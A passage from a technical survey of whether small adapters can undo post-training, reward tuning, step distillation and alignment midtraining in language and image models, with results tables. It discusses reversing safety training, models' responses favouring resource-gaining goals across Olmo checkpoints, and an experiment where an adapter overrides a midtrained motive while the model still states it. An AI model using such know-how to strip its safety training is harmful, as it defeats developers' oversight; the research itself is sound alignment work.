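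Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, repeated the basic design on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, with three random seeds. They also found rapid reversal, and it worked in the other direction as well. Models that had learned broadly harmful behaviour from narrow training lost most of it after a few steps on ordinary data. But the rebound was fast however long the first stage had lasted, which fits poorly with the prediction that deeper alignment reverses faster. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) explains that prediction by a stronger restoring force on a model that has moved further from its stable state. Nobody appears to have published an outright failure to replicate the elasticity experiments.

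Huang and colleagues propose that the variety of the responses matters, as well as the amount of data. In the simplest case of their theory, the pull against the current behaviour is

−π⁺ × Σ(aᵢ²) + π⁻ × Σ(bᵢ²)

where π⁺ and π⁻ are the probabilities of an aligned and a non-aligned response, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the next-token probabilities within each kind. The sum Σ(aᵢ²) is 1 if every aligned response begins with the same token, and 0.1 if ten openings are equally likely. Uniform responses should therefore be easier to reverse. In their experiments, safety training on a fixed template did reverse faster than training on varied responses, even when the second stage used general instructions unrelated to safety.

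Their most important result for reversal is that a reversed model can retain a trace of its original training. They chose reversed models whose behaviour scores were close to the starting model's, then repeated the original training. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the models relearned the behaviour. Models with similar scores can therefore differ in ways the scores don't measure. The experiments cover only SFT on limited data, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning leaves a similar trace.

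### Losing reinforcement-learned reasoning by accident

Developers sometimes reverse post-training without meaning to. *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026) warns that continued pretraining on raw text may damage an instruct model's ability to follow instructions. Morris used much the same kind of training to try to bring back base-model behaviour, which these developers want to avoid. To reduce the risk, the paper also tests the method from *Shadow-FT*, which trains the adapter on the base model and then attaches it to the instruct model.

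Reasoning learned through reinforcement learning can be just as fragile. In *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA*, Fang, Tzou and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B on MATH problems and Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K. They then trained ordinary LoRAs with SFT on eight commonsense question sets and a tool-use task, one at a time, and retested the models on mathematics.

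| Model and test | After GRPO | Ordinary LoRA, commonsense (average of 8) | Ordinary LoRA, tool use | Null-Basis LoRA, commonsense (average of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 63.8% | 8.3% | 58.2% | 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 80.1% | 9.4% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

A small adapter can clearly stop a model trained with reinforcement learning from solving problems. But the base model could probably solve far more than 8 per cent of them, so the low score, like those of the collapsed high-rank adapters, is not evidence of a return to base-model behaviour. The pattern of falling scores suggests that the models had stopped writing out their working. In one set of tests after ordinary LoRA training, the 3-billion-weight model fell from 84.2 per cent to zero on GSM8K, which needs several steps of arithmetic, and from 65.9 to 42.0 per cent on the science and mathematics part of MMLU,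 where it only has to choose an answer. Training on short answers to commonsense questions could easily have this effect, and the tool-use training did much less damage.

Null-Basis LoRA avoids the loss by limiting which inputs the adapter can respond to. Fang and colleagues run the model on reasoning problems and record the inputs H to each adapted matrix. They find the directions that account for 99 per cent of the squared size of those inputs, and collect the remaining directions in a matrix N. The adapter then has the form

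ΔW = BCNᵀ

where only B and C are trainable. Because HN is close to zero, the adapter barely changes the layer's output on reasoning problems. The remaining directions made up about 29 to 45 per cent of the total on average, depending on the kind of matrix, which left enough room to learn the new tasks about as well as an ordinary LoRA.

The same constraint shows why an adapter might reverse fine-tuning on one kind of text and not another. If web pages and chats produced inputs along completely different directions, an adapter trained on web pages could restore base-like behaviour on web pages without affecting chats. Real inputs overlap, so the separation would be only partial. An adapter's rank is little guide to the degree of separation, because a rank-16 adapter can respond to directions that are prominent in chats or nearly absent from them.

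### A test with public checkpoints

A model family with a public checkpoint from every stage would allow researchers to measure the error that Morris could not. Olmo 3 is the best candidate. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists 13 of its checkpoints with 7 billion weights, including several with different training histories from the same base. They allow a separate test for each stage:

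| Model to reverse | Earlier checkpoint | Training to undo |
|---|---|---|
| RL-Zero Math | Base | RLVR only |
| Think | Think-DPO | RLVR after SFT and DPO |
| Think | Think-SFT | DPO and RLVR |
| Think | Base | SFT, DPO and RLVR |

RL-Zero is the easiest case to interpret because it had no supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Reversing Think is closer to what Morris attempted, but the outcome could be ambiguous because the reinforcement-learning and SFT updates are nearly perpendicular, so an adapter might remove one and leave the other. Researchers should measure the distance from each repaired model to every earlier checkpoint, not just to the base.

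The experiment would train adapters on ordinary web text at ranks from 1 to several hundred, with full-weight training as a comparison, and tune the learning rate separately at each rank. A second set of adapters would learn directly from the earlier checkpoint's probabilities by minimising KL(earlier ‖ repaired). This would reverse the direction of Akgül and colleagues' distillation experiment. If the adapters trained on probabilities succeed and those trained on web text fail, the obstacle is the training text rather than rank. If both fail at low rank and succeed at high rank, the reversal needs a higher-rank adapter.

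The main measure would be the share of the original divergence that the adapter removes:

recovery = 1 − KL(earlier ‖ repaired) / KL(earlier ‖ post-trained)

A value of 1 means complete distribution recovery, 0 means no improvement, and a negative value means the adapter moved the model further from the base model. Researchers would need to measure recovery separately on web pages, mathematics, plain-text dialogues, the chat template and text written by the models. If recovery were 0.9 on web pages and 0.1 in the chat template, the critics of gpt-oss-20b-base would be largely right.

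An essential control is to train the same adapter on the original base model with the same web pages, which would show how far the text alone moves that model. If the adapted base model ends up as far from the original as the repaired model does, the repaired model's remaining error may come from the web text and not from lasting effects of post-training.

Behaviour scores can't replace these measurements. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) restored safety behaviour to a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and compared its losses on individual examples with those of the original instruct model. The correlation was 0.996 on the harmful requests that the method targeted, but only 0.460 on general instructions. Even with a perfect correlation, every loss could be too high by the same amount.

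A behaviour can also have the same rate at more than one point in training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tested Olmo 3 checkpoints for responses that favour goals useful for almost any purpose, such as gaining resources. The rate was 25.0 per cent after SFT, 38.2 per cent after DPO and 46.1 per cent at step 200 of RLVR. The final model's rate was below the SFT level, so the rate must have passed 25 per cent again late in RLVR. A repaired model with a rate of 25 per cent could therefore resemble the SFT checkpoint, a late RLVR checkpoint or neither.

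Other measures barely change during the training stage that the adapter is meant to reverse. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), OLMo 2 7B failed to recall information from its prompt 194 times in 400 as a base model, 58 times after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. A perfect reversal of RLVR would add only about one failure, too few to detect on this test, while a reversal of SFT should be obvious.

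These studies show that the checkpoints can be used for stage-by-stage comparisons, but as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published the reversal test. Morris told VentureBeat in 2025 that the next step would be to try the method on instruct models such as Qwen's. Many of those models have public base versions, so even that smaller experiment could measure the error.

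## Reversing reward training and distillation in diffusion models

Developers often fine-tune image models on a reward by training a LoRA, which they can later weaken or remove. They have also published adapters that undo step distillation, the training that lets a model make an image in a few steps instead of dozens. These adapters are weak evidence that one could undo reinforcement learning that updated all of a model's weights.

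### Two ways to train against a reward

Denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO) treats image generation as a series of decisions. At each step, the model starts from a noisy image xₜ and samples a slightly cleaner one, xₜ₋₁. A reward model scores only the finished image x₀, and training then changes the probability of every step that led to it:

update ∝ r(x₀) × Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, prompt)

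Each ∇ term is the direction in weight space that makes one step more likely. DDPO normalises the rewards, so training makes the steps that produced below-average images less likely. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, which are newer, compare several images from the same prompt, as GRPO does with text. Many recent image models denoise without randomness after the starting noise, so Flow-GRPO adds noise at each step to give the step a probability.

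DDPO works with any reward, even one that returns only a number. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, which calculates how the score would change with each pixel and traces that effect back through the denoising steps to the weights. This works with most reward models because they are neural networks. DRaFT trained more than 200 times faster than DDPO on a score for aesthetic quality.

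Backpropagating the reward through all 50 denoising steps made the gradients explode. It raised Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 0.270 to 0.303 on HPSv2, a reward model trained on people's choices between images. Backpropagating through only the last step raised the score to 0.347.

DRaFT differentiates the reward directly, so it is not strictly reinforcement learning. But both methods maximise the average reward of the model's own images and can fail in the same way. To save memory, Clark and colleagues trained only a LoRA, with rank 8 in small experiments and rank 32 in large ones.

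### Over-optimisation and lost variety

The best DRaFT model reached 0.354 on HPSv2. When Clark and colleagues trained the same model on PickScore, another predictor of human preferences, its HPSv2 score rose only about a fifth as much, to 0.287. Much of the larger gain may therefore come from features that HPSv2 in particular rewards. The tuned models sometimes drew elaborate pictures when the prompt asked for a simple one. After long training on the aesthetic score, they made nearly the same image every time.

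In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) prove that the objective of maximising average reward is enough on its own to cause this collapse, which Clark and colleagues attribute to deficiencies in the rewards. If one picture of a unicorn scores 0.90 and every other scores 0.89 or less, a model that maximises average reward should always draw the first. A better reward model that still scored each image separately would not prevent this, unless several images tied for the highest score.

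A KL penalty prevents total collapse in theory, but a weak one preserves very little variety. Suppose the base model generates two compositions equally often and their rewards differ by 0.1. With penalty strength β, the ideal tuned model generates the higher-reward one exp(0.1/β) times as often as the other. The lower-reward composition then makes up 0.7 per cent of images at β = 0.02 and about one in 485 million at β = 0.005.

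Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, point out a further problem in practice. Training calculates the penalty on images that the current model generates, so once the model stops producing a composition, the penalty no longer pushes it back. They measured the resulting loss in two versions of Stable Diffusion trained on PickScore:

| Model and training | Reward | DreamSim diversity | Vendi score | Recall |
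|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, base | 0.27 | 0.75 | 79.0 | 1.00 |
| + DDPO | 0.59 | 0.40 | 39.2 | 0.22 |
| + DRIFT | 0.92 | 0.57 | 44.9 | 0.30 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, base | 0.17 | 0.65 | 72.7 | 1.00 |
| + GRPO | 0.74 | 0.38 | 36.2 | 0.07 |
| + GRPO with KL penalty | 0.74 | 0.40 | 39.1 | 0.08 |
| + DRIFT | 0.91 | 0.47 | 44.0 | 0.17 |

DreamSim diversity measures how different the images look from one another. The Vendi score estimates the number of distinct images in a set, using the same entropy formula as effective rank. Recall is the share of the base model's range of images that the trained model still covers. DRIFT, Liu and colleagues' method, adds a reward for variety and reduces the loss of diversity, but its models still cover less than a third of the base model's range.

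Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether models can still vary their images when the prompt demands it. Their benchmark, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts that specify a person's features, an artistic style, a layout or a kind of lighting and tone. They trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image model, on a later version of HPSv2:

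| Training | Preference score (HPSv2.1) | Style coverage | Spread of layouts | Variation in tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.310 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO lost three quarters of the style coverage, and its images for different prompts often had nearly identical faces. SRPO increased variety on three of the benchmark's four measures, including one for faces, but lowered the preference score. D²-Align, Chen and colleagues' own method, corrects the reward for a bias towards smooth, glossy pictures. It raised the preference score and all four measures of variety.

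Reward training therefore doesn't always reduce diversity. Reversing D²-Align would make the model's images less varied, so a rise in diversity is not in itself evidence that a model is returning to its base.

### Turning a reward adapter down

If the reward training used a LoRA, the adapter contains the whole update, and anyone can reduce its strength:

W(α′) = W_base + α′ΔW_LoRA

This is the same interpolation as between base and instruct language models, but with a low-rank update.

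Clark and colleagues tried a range of values for α′ with adapters trained on HPSv2 and PickScore. For a fixed prompt and starting noise, the image changed smoothly from the original Stable Diffusion picture to the more detailed, saturated one that the reward favoured. Adding the two adapters together at different strengths blended their styles.

They also compared scaling against early stopping and against a KL penalty during training. They trained on HPSv2 and used PickScore as a second measure of whether the images had improved. Scaling worked best, but their KL penalty applied only to the last denoising step, when the composition is largely settled, so a penalty on every step might have done better.

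Although the adapter was trained through the last sampling step, applying it early in sampling also improved the results. When Clark and colleagues switched it on only for the end of sampling, it had to be active for at least 10 to 20 of the 50 steps to change the image much.

### Why scaling resembles a penalty

Jena and colleagues give a theoretical reason why scaling works as a substitute for regularisation. Let f be the loss that training minimises, in this case the negative of the average reward, and suppose the tuned weights θ_tuned = θ_base + Δ are at a minimum of f. If f is convex nearby, then

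f(θ) ≈ f(θ_tuned) + (θ − θ_tuned)ᵀH(θ − θ_tuned)

where the matrix H describes the curvature of the loss, or how quickly it rises in each direction. Now add a penalty on distance from the base model, weighted by the same curvature:

α(θ − θ_base)ᵀH(θ − θ_base)

At the new minimum, the two forces balance:

H(θ − θ_tuned) + αH(θ − θ_base) = 0

θ = θ_base + Δ/(1 + α)

Scaling the adapter by α′ = 1/(1 + α) therefore gives the same weights as retraining with a penalty of strength α. At α = 1, the pulls towards the base and towards higher reward are equal, so the minimum is halfway between the base and tuned weights, and α′ = 0.5. For example, if tuning moved one weight from 0 to 4, the combined loss is h(θ − 4)² + hθ², which is smallest at θ = 2 whatever the curvature h. At α = 3, a quarter of the update remains, and only an infinitely strong penalty would remove all of it.

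The lemma describes this as an L2 penalty, which treats all weight changes equally, but the proof requires a penalty weighted by curvature. The two penalties give very different results when curvature varies between directions. Suppose the curvature is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and α = 1. The curvature-weighted penalty halves the update in both directions. An L2 penalty would keep 91 per cent of the update in the first direction, where changes strongly affect the reward, and 9 per cent in the second, where they have little effect. Scaling may therefore lose more reward than necessary for each unit of distance it moves the weights towards the base.

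The assumptions are also doubtful for reward training. Without a penalty, the optimum is a model that always generates the same image for a given prompt, and developers usually stop training well before that, so the tuned weights are probably not at a minimum. The quadratic approximation would also have to hold all the way back to the base model. The lemma is best read as explaining why modest scaling gives sensible results.

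### The measured trade-off

Jena and colleagues trained LoRAs on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger SDXL, using PickScore and HPSv2 as rewards. They generated 50 images for each of 40 complex prompts and compared the images' diversity with the base model's. In all four combinations of model and reward, lowering α′ reduced reward and increased diversity.

The trade-off looked better on some measures than on others. Scaling was competitive with the best method on Fréchet inception distance, which compares the average and spread of features in two sets of images. But recall stayed low and the images still varied too little, especially for SDXL. A partly scaled model could therefore look close to its base on average while still missing many of the base model's compositions.

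Scaling tended to beat a KL penalty for the models trained on PickScore but seemed to do worse than the penalty for those trained on HPSv2. Adjusting the scaling took far less compute, since each new KL setting required another training run of 32 GPU-hours.

Both methods act on every denoising step, which Jena and colleagues think is a mistake. They argue that early steps choose among the possible compositions and later steps add detail. Their alternative, annealed importance guidance, runs both models and mixes their predictions in proportions that change over time:

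prediction = γ(t) × base + (1 − γ(t)) × tuned

The weight γ starts at 1, so the base model determines the composition, and falls to 0, so the tuned model finishes the picture. This method gave a better trade-off than scaling or a KL penalty, though its advantage was smaller for the HPSv2 models. In a study with 36 people and more than 1,500 votes, participants generally preferred the method's images to the fully tuned model's for both variety and quality.

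The method helps identify the sampling steps where the tuned model loses diversity, though it does not change the weights. If using the base model for the early steps restores most of the diversity, the tuned model must lose it mainly in those steps. An adapter meant to restore diversity might then need to change the model's predictions only at high noise levels.

All these experiments weaken a fine-tune that was low-rank from the start, as did the recovery of Stable Diffusion's weights from several LoRA copies. Severe collapse occurred even with LoRAs, so an update of modest rank can cause it. However, the experiments do not show what rank a new adapter would need to cancel a full-weight update.

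### Adapters that undo step distillation

Jaret Burkett, a developer who publishes as ostris, has made adapters for three step-distilled models because, as ostris explains in *FLUX.1-schnell-training-adapter*, ordinary fine-tuning damages such models. FLUX.1-schnell can make an image in one to four steps, but each further training step breaks down more of this ability. A LoRA trained on pictures of someone's dog would add the dog but also make the model slow or its images poor.

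The solution is to undo the distillation temporarily:

during training: W_turbo + ΔW_de-distil + ΔW_dog

afterwards: W_turbo + ΔW_dog

Only the dog adapter changes during training. Because the de-distillation adapter has already broken down the distillation, the dog adapter has less of that change to learn. Removing the de-distillation adapter after training restores the distilled model's speed. *Shadow-FT* used a similar method with base and instruct language models.

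Burkett's *Z-Image-Turbo Training Adapter* describes how to make an adapter by generating thousands of images of various sizes and shapes with the fast model, then training a LoRA on them at a low learning rate of 0.00001. Burkett says this breaks down the distillation while preserving the model's existing knowledge. *Krea-2-Turbo Training Adapter*, by ostris, gives the same recipe for another fast model.

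The ordinary denoising loss explains why training a model on its own pictures would change it at all. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the clean images that could have produced a noisy one. If a pixel is equally likely to be black or white, that average is grey. A 50-step model can predict grey at first, because later steps will determine the colour. A model with only a few steps has to predict black or white almost immediately. Resuming ordinary training pushes the early predictions back towards the average, so the model needs many steps again. The pictures contain little that is new to the model, so most of the adapter's change should produce this shift.

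Burkett calls the method "really just a hack" and says it slows the loss of distillation but doesn't prevent it. It suits short training runs on a style, a character or a concept. During long runs, the new adapter gradually breaks down the distillation too, and removing the de-distillation adapter then leaves artefacts in the images.

The Z-Image-Turbo adapter can also stay on during image generation to remove the "Turbo" from the model. For longer training, Burkett made a complete fine-tuned model, *Z-Image-De-Turbo*, instead of an adapter. Burkett recommends 20 to 30 steps per image for this model, compared with 8 for Turbo, and says it can be trained much further than Turbo with the adapter. Similarly, ostris's *OpenFLUX.1* is a version of FLUX.1-schnell with the distillation trained out.

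These projects make it plausible that a small adapter can undo much of step distillation, but the evidence is mostly practical experience. Their descriptions do not include the adapters' rank or any measurement of how close the resulting models are to the ones before distillation.

The choice of training images also limits what the method can recover. An adapter trained perfectly on Turbo's own images would give a slower model with the same distribution of finished images. If Turbo gives most portraits the same pose, most portraits in the training set will have it too, and training on them would not restore the other poses. The same applies to any look that a reward has favoured. The method therefore tends to preserve the effects of reinforcement learning, and its success in removing distillation is not evidence that an adapter can remove those effects.

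### Distillation and reinforcement learning in Z-Image-Turbo

Z-Image-Turbo's developers combined distillation with reinforcement learning. According to the technical report, *Z-Image*, the model before distillation needed about 100 network evaluations per image, because each of its 50 steps ran the network once with the prompt and once without. The distillation stage reduced this to 8. It also included a reinforcement-learning objective, with the distillation loss used to limit over-optimisation. The developers then trained the model further with DPO and GRPO.

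DPO used qualities that a program could check, such as whether an image had correctly spelled text and the right number of objects. GRPO then optimised a reward for realism, aesthetic quality and following the prompt. Realism included whether an image looked AI-generated, so removing this training might make images look more artificial as well as more varied.

The model card, *Z Image Turbo*, rates the diversity of three models in the family:

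| Model | Training | Diversity | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Omni-Base | Pretraining | High | Still to come in January 2026 |
| Z-Image | Pretraining and SFT | Medium | 27 January 2026 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | The above, then distillation, DPO and reinforcement learning | Low | 26 November 2025 |

The decline from high to medium must come from SFT, which the developers designed to narrow the model's output to high-quality images. The decline from medium to low could come from distillation, reinforcement learning or both. The developers don't list a model from between those two stages, so outsiders can't separate their effects.

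Burkett made Z-Image-De-Turbo before Z-Image was available for comparison. Because De-Turbo is de-distilled, both models can run for 50 steps, so researchers could now measure how far apart their predictions are at each step. They couldn't do this with the original 8-step Turbo. Z-Image has had SFT, so it is not strictly the base model, and a close match would mean the adapter had undone only what came after SFT. A poor match would be hard to interpret, since the remaining difference could be leftover distillation or intact reinforcement learning.

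### Restoring variety with the slow model as a guide

One developer has used a slower model to bring back some of Turbo's lost variety. F16, in *Z-Image-Turbo-SDA*, trained an adapter that keeps the 8-step speed but makes the composition depend more on the starting noise. For each prompt, the training takes two different noise samples and compares how the predicted image changes from one to the other in the fast model and in a 50-step teacher:

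loss = 1 − cos(change in fast model, change in teacher)

The program first blurs the changes, so that only large features such as pose and layout count. It then compares them by cosine similarity, which depends only on their direction. A second loss keeps the fast model close to its original predictions to protect sharpness.

F16 generated 16 images for each of a set of complex prompts and measured how different they looked, using LPIPS:

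| Model | LPIPS between images | Standard deviation of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Turbo, 8 steps | 0.564 | 0.190 |
| Turbo + adapter, 8 steps | 0.691 | 0.209 |
| Teacher, 50 steps | 0.745 | 0.243 |

The adapter closed 70 per cent of the gap in LPIPS but only 36 per cent of the gap in pixel variation. F16 describes the second result as a success because the aim was a sharp, fast model with more varied compositions, but it also suggests that the images still differ from the teacher's in other ways. The more varied version also drew hands and limbs less reliably. Further training reduced this problem but also removed some of the variety. The released version recovers 58 per cent of the gap in LPIPS and can still make anatomical errors in complex poses.

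F16 attributes the lost variety to distillation. But Turbo was also trained with reinforcement learning, which can cause the same loss, so the adapter may have reversed some of the effects of both. The experiment can't establish how much of each effect the adapter reversed.

The adapter was also not low-rank in the usual sense. It used a Kronecker product, which builds a large matrix by multiplying each entry of a small matrix by an entire second matrix. For example, an 8 by 8 matrix and a 512 by 512 matrix can produce an update for a 4096 by 4096 weight matrix. Together they have 262,208 parameters, about as many as a rank-32 LoRA, but their product can have the full rank of 4096. Like one-bit compression of chat updates, this adapter is a small correction that need not be low-rank, and it may succeed where a LoRA of the same size would fail.

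### What a direct test would need

None of these projects trained a new adapter to undo full-weight reinforcement learning in an image model and compared the result with the original base model. The evidence covers reward adapters whose strength users can reduce, distillation whose effects fade with further training, and one fast model whose mixed training history makes the cause of its changes unclear.

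Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium would be a good model for the test, because its weights are public and Liu and colleagues have already measured how much diversity it can lose. Researchers could train all its weights with GRPO, without any distillation, so that the tuned model and the base used the same denoising steps. They could then train adapters of different ranks to reproduce the base model's predictions, minimising

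Σₜ ‖prediction of repaired model(xₜ) − prediction of base model(xₜ)‖²

If the adapter were trained on noisy images xₜ from the collapsed model, it would see few of the compositions that reward training had made rare, whereas images from the base model would include them at their original frequency. If the adapter succeeded only with the base model's images, that would mean a low-rank repair exists but the tuned model's own images don't contain enough information to find it.

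Diversity alone would be a misleading measure of success. Liu and colleagues tested CADS, a method that makes images more varied by adding noise to the prompt's representation during generation. On the base Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it raised DreamSim diversity from 0.65 to 0.69 but reduced recall from 1.00 to 0.70, so the images missed nearly a third of the model's original range. Researchers would need to report recall and the distance between predictions at each step, along with the reward.

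A second version of the test would train the adapter on ordinary captioned photographs, without access to the base model. This is the image equivalent of Morris's training on web pages and has the same weakness, because the model would move towards the distribution of the photographs rather than the base model's.

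## Whether a small adapter can override midtraining

Midtraining might be harder to reverse than post-training, for three reasons. It usually involves far more tokens, and elasticity theory predicts that what a model learns from a larger dataset is harder to undo with later training. It also comes earlier, so subtracting every post-training update leaves it in place. Finally, it uses text in the same form as pretraining data, which may store knowledge in a model more effectively. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) taught Anthropic's models about the company's constitution for Claude, which describes how Claude should behave. Models trained on documents recalled the facts better than those trained on the same material rewritten as chats.

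In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) midtrained a model on 190 million tokens of documents to give it a motive, then trained a LoRA on a small number of examples that favoured a different one. The model mostly stopped acting on the first motive, but it could still recite that motive and claimed to endorse it.

### The trading charter

The researchers invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading voyages to crews. A clerk with the Coin motive picks the crew with the lowest total price. A clerk with the Charter motive ignores price and picks the qualifying crew with the fewest voyages that year, using three further rules to break ties. A crew qualifies if it is skilled enough, has made fewer than three voyages that week and has any specialty the voyage requires.

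Midtraining changed all the weights. The midtraining documents were memos, manuals, news articles and similar texts about clerks who follow one of the motives, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. The researchers trained the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, which has 110 billion weights, on 47.5 million tokens of these documents four times, or 190 million tokens in total. They trained a control model on ordinary text only. They then did instruction tuning on 100 million tokens and trained a LoRA on 8,192 examples of assignments. In GLM-4.5-Air, the LoRA had rank 64 and changed only the attention matrices. In the smaller Gemma 3 models, it had rank 32 and also changed the MLPs.

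Both motives lead to the same crew in the ambiguous training examples but to different crews in the tests. After training on ambiguous examples alone, the Charter-midtrained GLM-4.5-Air followed the Charter 90 per cent of the time, and the Coin-midtrained version chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the motive opposite to each model's midtraining, those rates fell to 13 and 46 per cent respectively.

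The paper gives three figures for the number of tokens in those 164 examples: 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000. The best estimate is about 80,000. Each example is 300 to 1,200 tokens long, so the total must be between 49,000 and 197,000, which rules out 45,000. A total of 80,000 means an average of 488 tokens per example, or 8 million for two passes through all 8,192 examples, which fits the paper's stated fine-tuning budget of 2 to 10 million. A total of 180,000 would mean 18 million, unless it already counts both passes. Only about 2 per cent of each example is the answer, and the training loss covered only the answer, so the model learned the opposing motive from roughly 1,600 tokens.

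### Why so few examples were enough

The figure of 2 per cent understates the evidence against the midtrained motive, because the other 98 per cent of the examples fit both motives equally well. Every example that could distinguish between them supported the new one. Suppose a model starts with odds of 13 to 1 in favour of the Charter, and each conflicting example is ten times as likely under Coin. Two examples would change the odds to almost 8 to 1 against the Charter. Gradient training doesn't explicitly update odds in this way, but the calculation suggests why the ratio of 190 million tokens to 80,000 is a poor predictor of the outcome.

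The control models help separate the effect of midtraining from the effect of the examples. The table shows how often each model followed the Charter.

| Model and amount of Charter midtraining | Ambiguous examples only | Control | With 2% Coin examples | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, 50 million tokens | 65% | 22% | 9% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 27B, 190 million | 75% | 43% | 5% | 10% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 190 million | 90% | 37% | 13% | 5% |
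| GLM-4.5-Air, 1 billion | 89% | not trained | 17% | not trained |

In both Gemma models, the conflicting examples removed essentially all of midtraining's advantage over the control. In GLM-4.5-Air, they reduced that advantage from 53 points to 8. Five times as much midtraining raised the final rate by only 4 points.

The reverse case is less clear. Baines and colleagues describe the preference as reversing in both directions, but after training on Charter examples, the Coin-midtrained GLM-4.5-Air still chose Coin more often than the Charter, by 46 per cent to 38. The same examples reduced the control's Coin choices from 55 to 9 per cent. The midtrained model chose Coin 37 points more often than the control both before and after this training, so the examples greatly reduced Coin choices in both models without weakening the effect of midtraining. This may be an exception, since the same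 gap in Gemma 3 27B fell from 37 points to 6. Most results come from a single training run.

The overridden model followed the Charter 13 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for GLM-4.5-Air trained on ambiguous examples without Charter midtraining, so the adapter did more than restore the model's earlier behaviour. It also made the model sensitive to price. The crew that the Charter favoured cost about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest on average. When trained on ambiguous examples only, the model kept choosing this crew as the researchers raised its price, but after training on the conflicting examples, it chose the crew much less often as the price rose.

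### Overriding a motive and erasing knowledge

The researchers also questioned both Charter-midtrained versions of GLM-4.5-Air in ordinary chats, with no crews to assign. One version had seen only ambiguous examples and the other had seen the 2 per cent of Coin examples. They scored almost the same on a multiple-choice quiz about the Charter's rules, and recited about as many of the rules when asked how they would choose a crew. They were equally likely to bring the rules into unrelated questions, such as how to break a tie between two nurses, and about equally likely to prefer a fairness policy over a cheaper supplier.

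The adapter overrode the Charter motive in the assignment task, in the sense that something else determined what the model did, but it did not erase the model's knowledge of the Charter, which the model could still state or use. The model also still stated a preference for rules over profit, so the adapter's effect on motives may have been limited to tasks resembling the examples. The researchers tested new wordings of the assignment task, but the task itself was the same.

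The design made it likely that the model's knowledge of the Charter would survive. The adapter changed only GLM-4.5-Air's attention matrices, so the MLP weights stayed as they were after midtraining and instruction tuning. Changing the attention matrices could still have stopped the model from recalling the Charter, but the 164 examples rewarded only choosing a different crew.

By the three standards of reversal, the result is partial behaviour removal. It can't be distribution recovery, because a model from before midtraining could not recite this fictional Charter. Restoring the earlier distribution would require training the adapter on questions about the Charter as well as on assignments. It is unknown whether a low-rank adapter could do this.

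The experiment also does not show how small an adapter can be and still override midtraining, because Baines and colleagues varied the data but kept the adapter's rank fixed for each kind of model. The amount of information in the examples gives no reason to think that rank 64 was necessary. If each answer picks one of about five crews, it carries about 2.3 bits, so the 164 conflicting answers carry about 380 bits and the full set about 19,000. The rank-1 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B in the earlier calculation could hold around 6 million bits, though spare capacity does not guarantee success. Repeating the experiment at ranks from 1 to 64, and with full-weight training, would show how small the adapter can be.

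### Rules that the examples left out

Two of the Charter's seven rules for choosing a crew, the weekly limit and one tie-breaker, appeared in the midtraining documents but never determined an assignment in the fine-tuning examples. To test these two rules, the researchers used examples that all favoured the Charter. Both the midtrained models and the controls learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly. In cases that depended on the other two rules, midtraining raised GLM-4.5-Air's rate of correct choices from 19 to 53 per cent and Gemma 3 27B's from 26 to 37 per cent.

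Much of midtraining's effect seems to come from worked examples in the documents. In Gemma 3 12B, midtraining with the usual documents raised Charter-following after ambiguous fine-tuning from 22 to 65 per cent. When the researchers replaced the worked examples with descriptions of the rules, the rate reached only 37 per cent. Midtraining on descriptions may therefore give a model information about a rule without much tendency to act on it, which would make the behaviour easy to override.

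An adapter can weaken midtrained behaviour even when the adapter's training examples don't contradict that behaviour. In a second experiment, the researchers midtrained models on an invented programming language, Python 4. They then trained rank-64 adapters on programs that used four of the language's rules and didn't require four others. The table shows how often each model used the rules in tests designed to require them.

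| Model | Demonstrated rules, before → after 1,024 examples | Other rules, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 16% → 83% | 48% → 9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39% → 88% | 60% → 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 76% → 91% | 75% → 50% |

A model that stops using a rule may still encode it, so these figures are not evidence that the rules were erased. In a separate run, reinforcement learning with a Python 4 interpreter instead raised use of the other rules from a very low level to about 20 per cent.

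### Reinforcement learning on ambiguous cases

Baines and colleagues also replaced supervised training with GRPO. They needed a model that could already reason, so they midtrained the base version of Gemma 4 26B and added the resulting weight change to the public instruct model. They rewarded the model only on ambiguous cases, where it would earn the same reward for acting on either motive.

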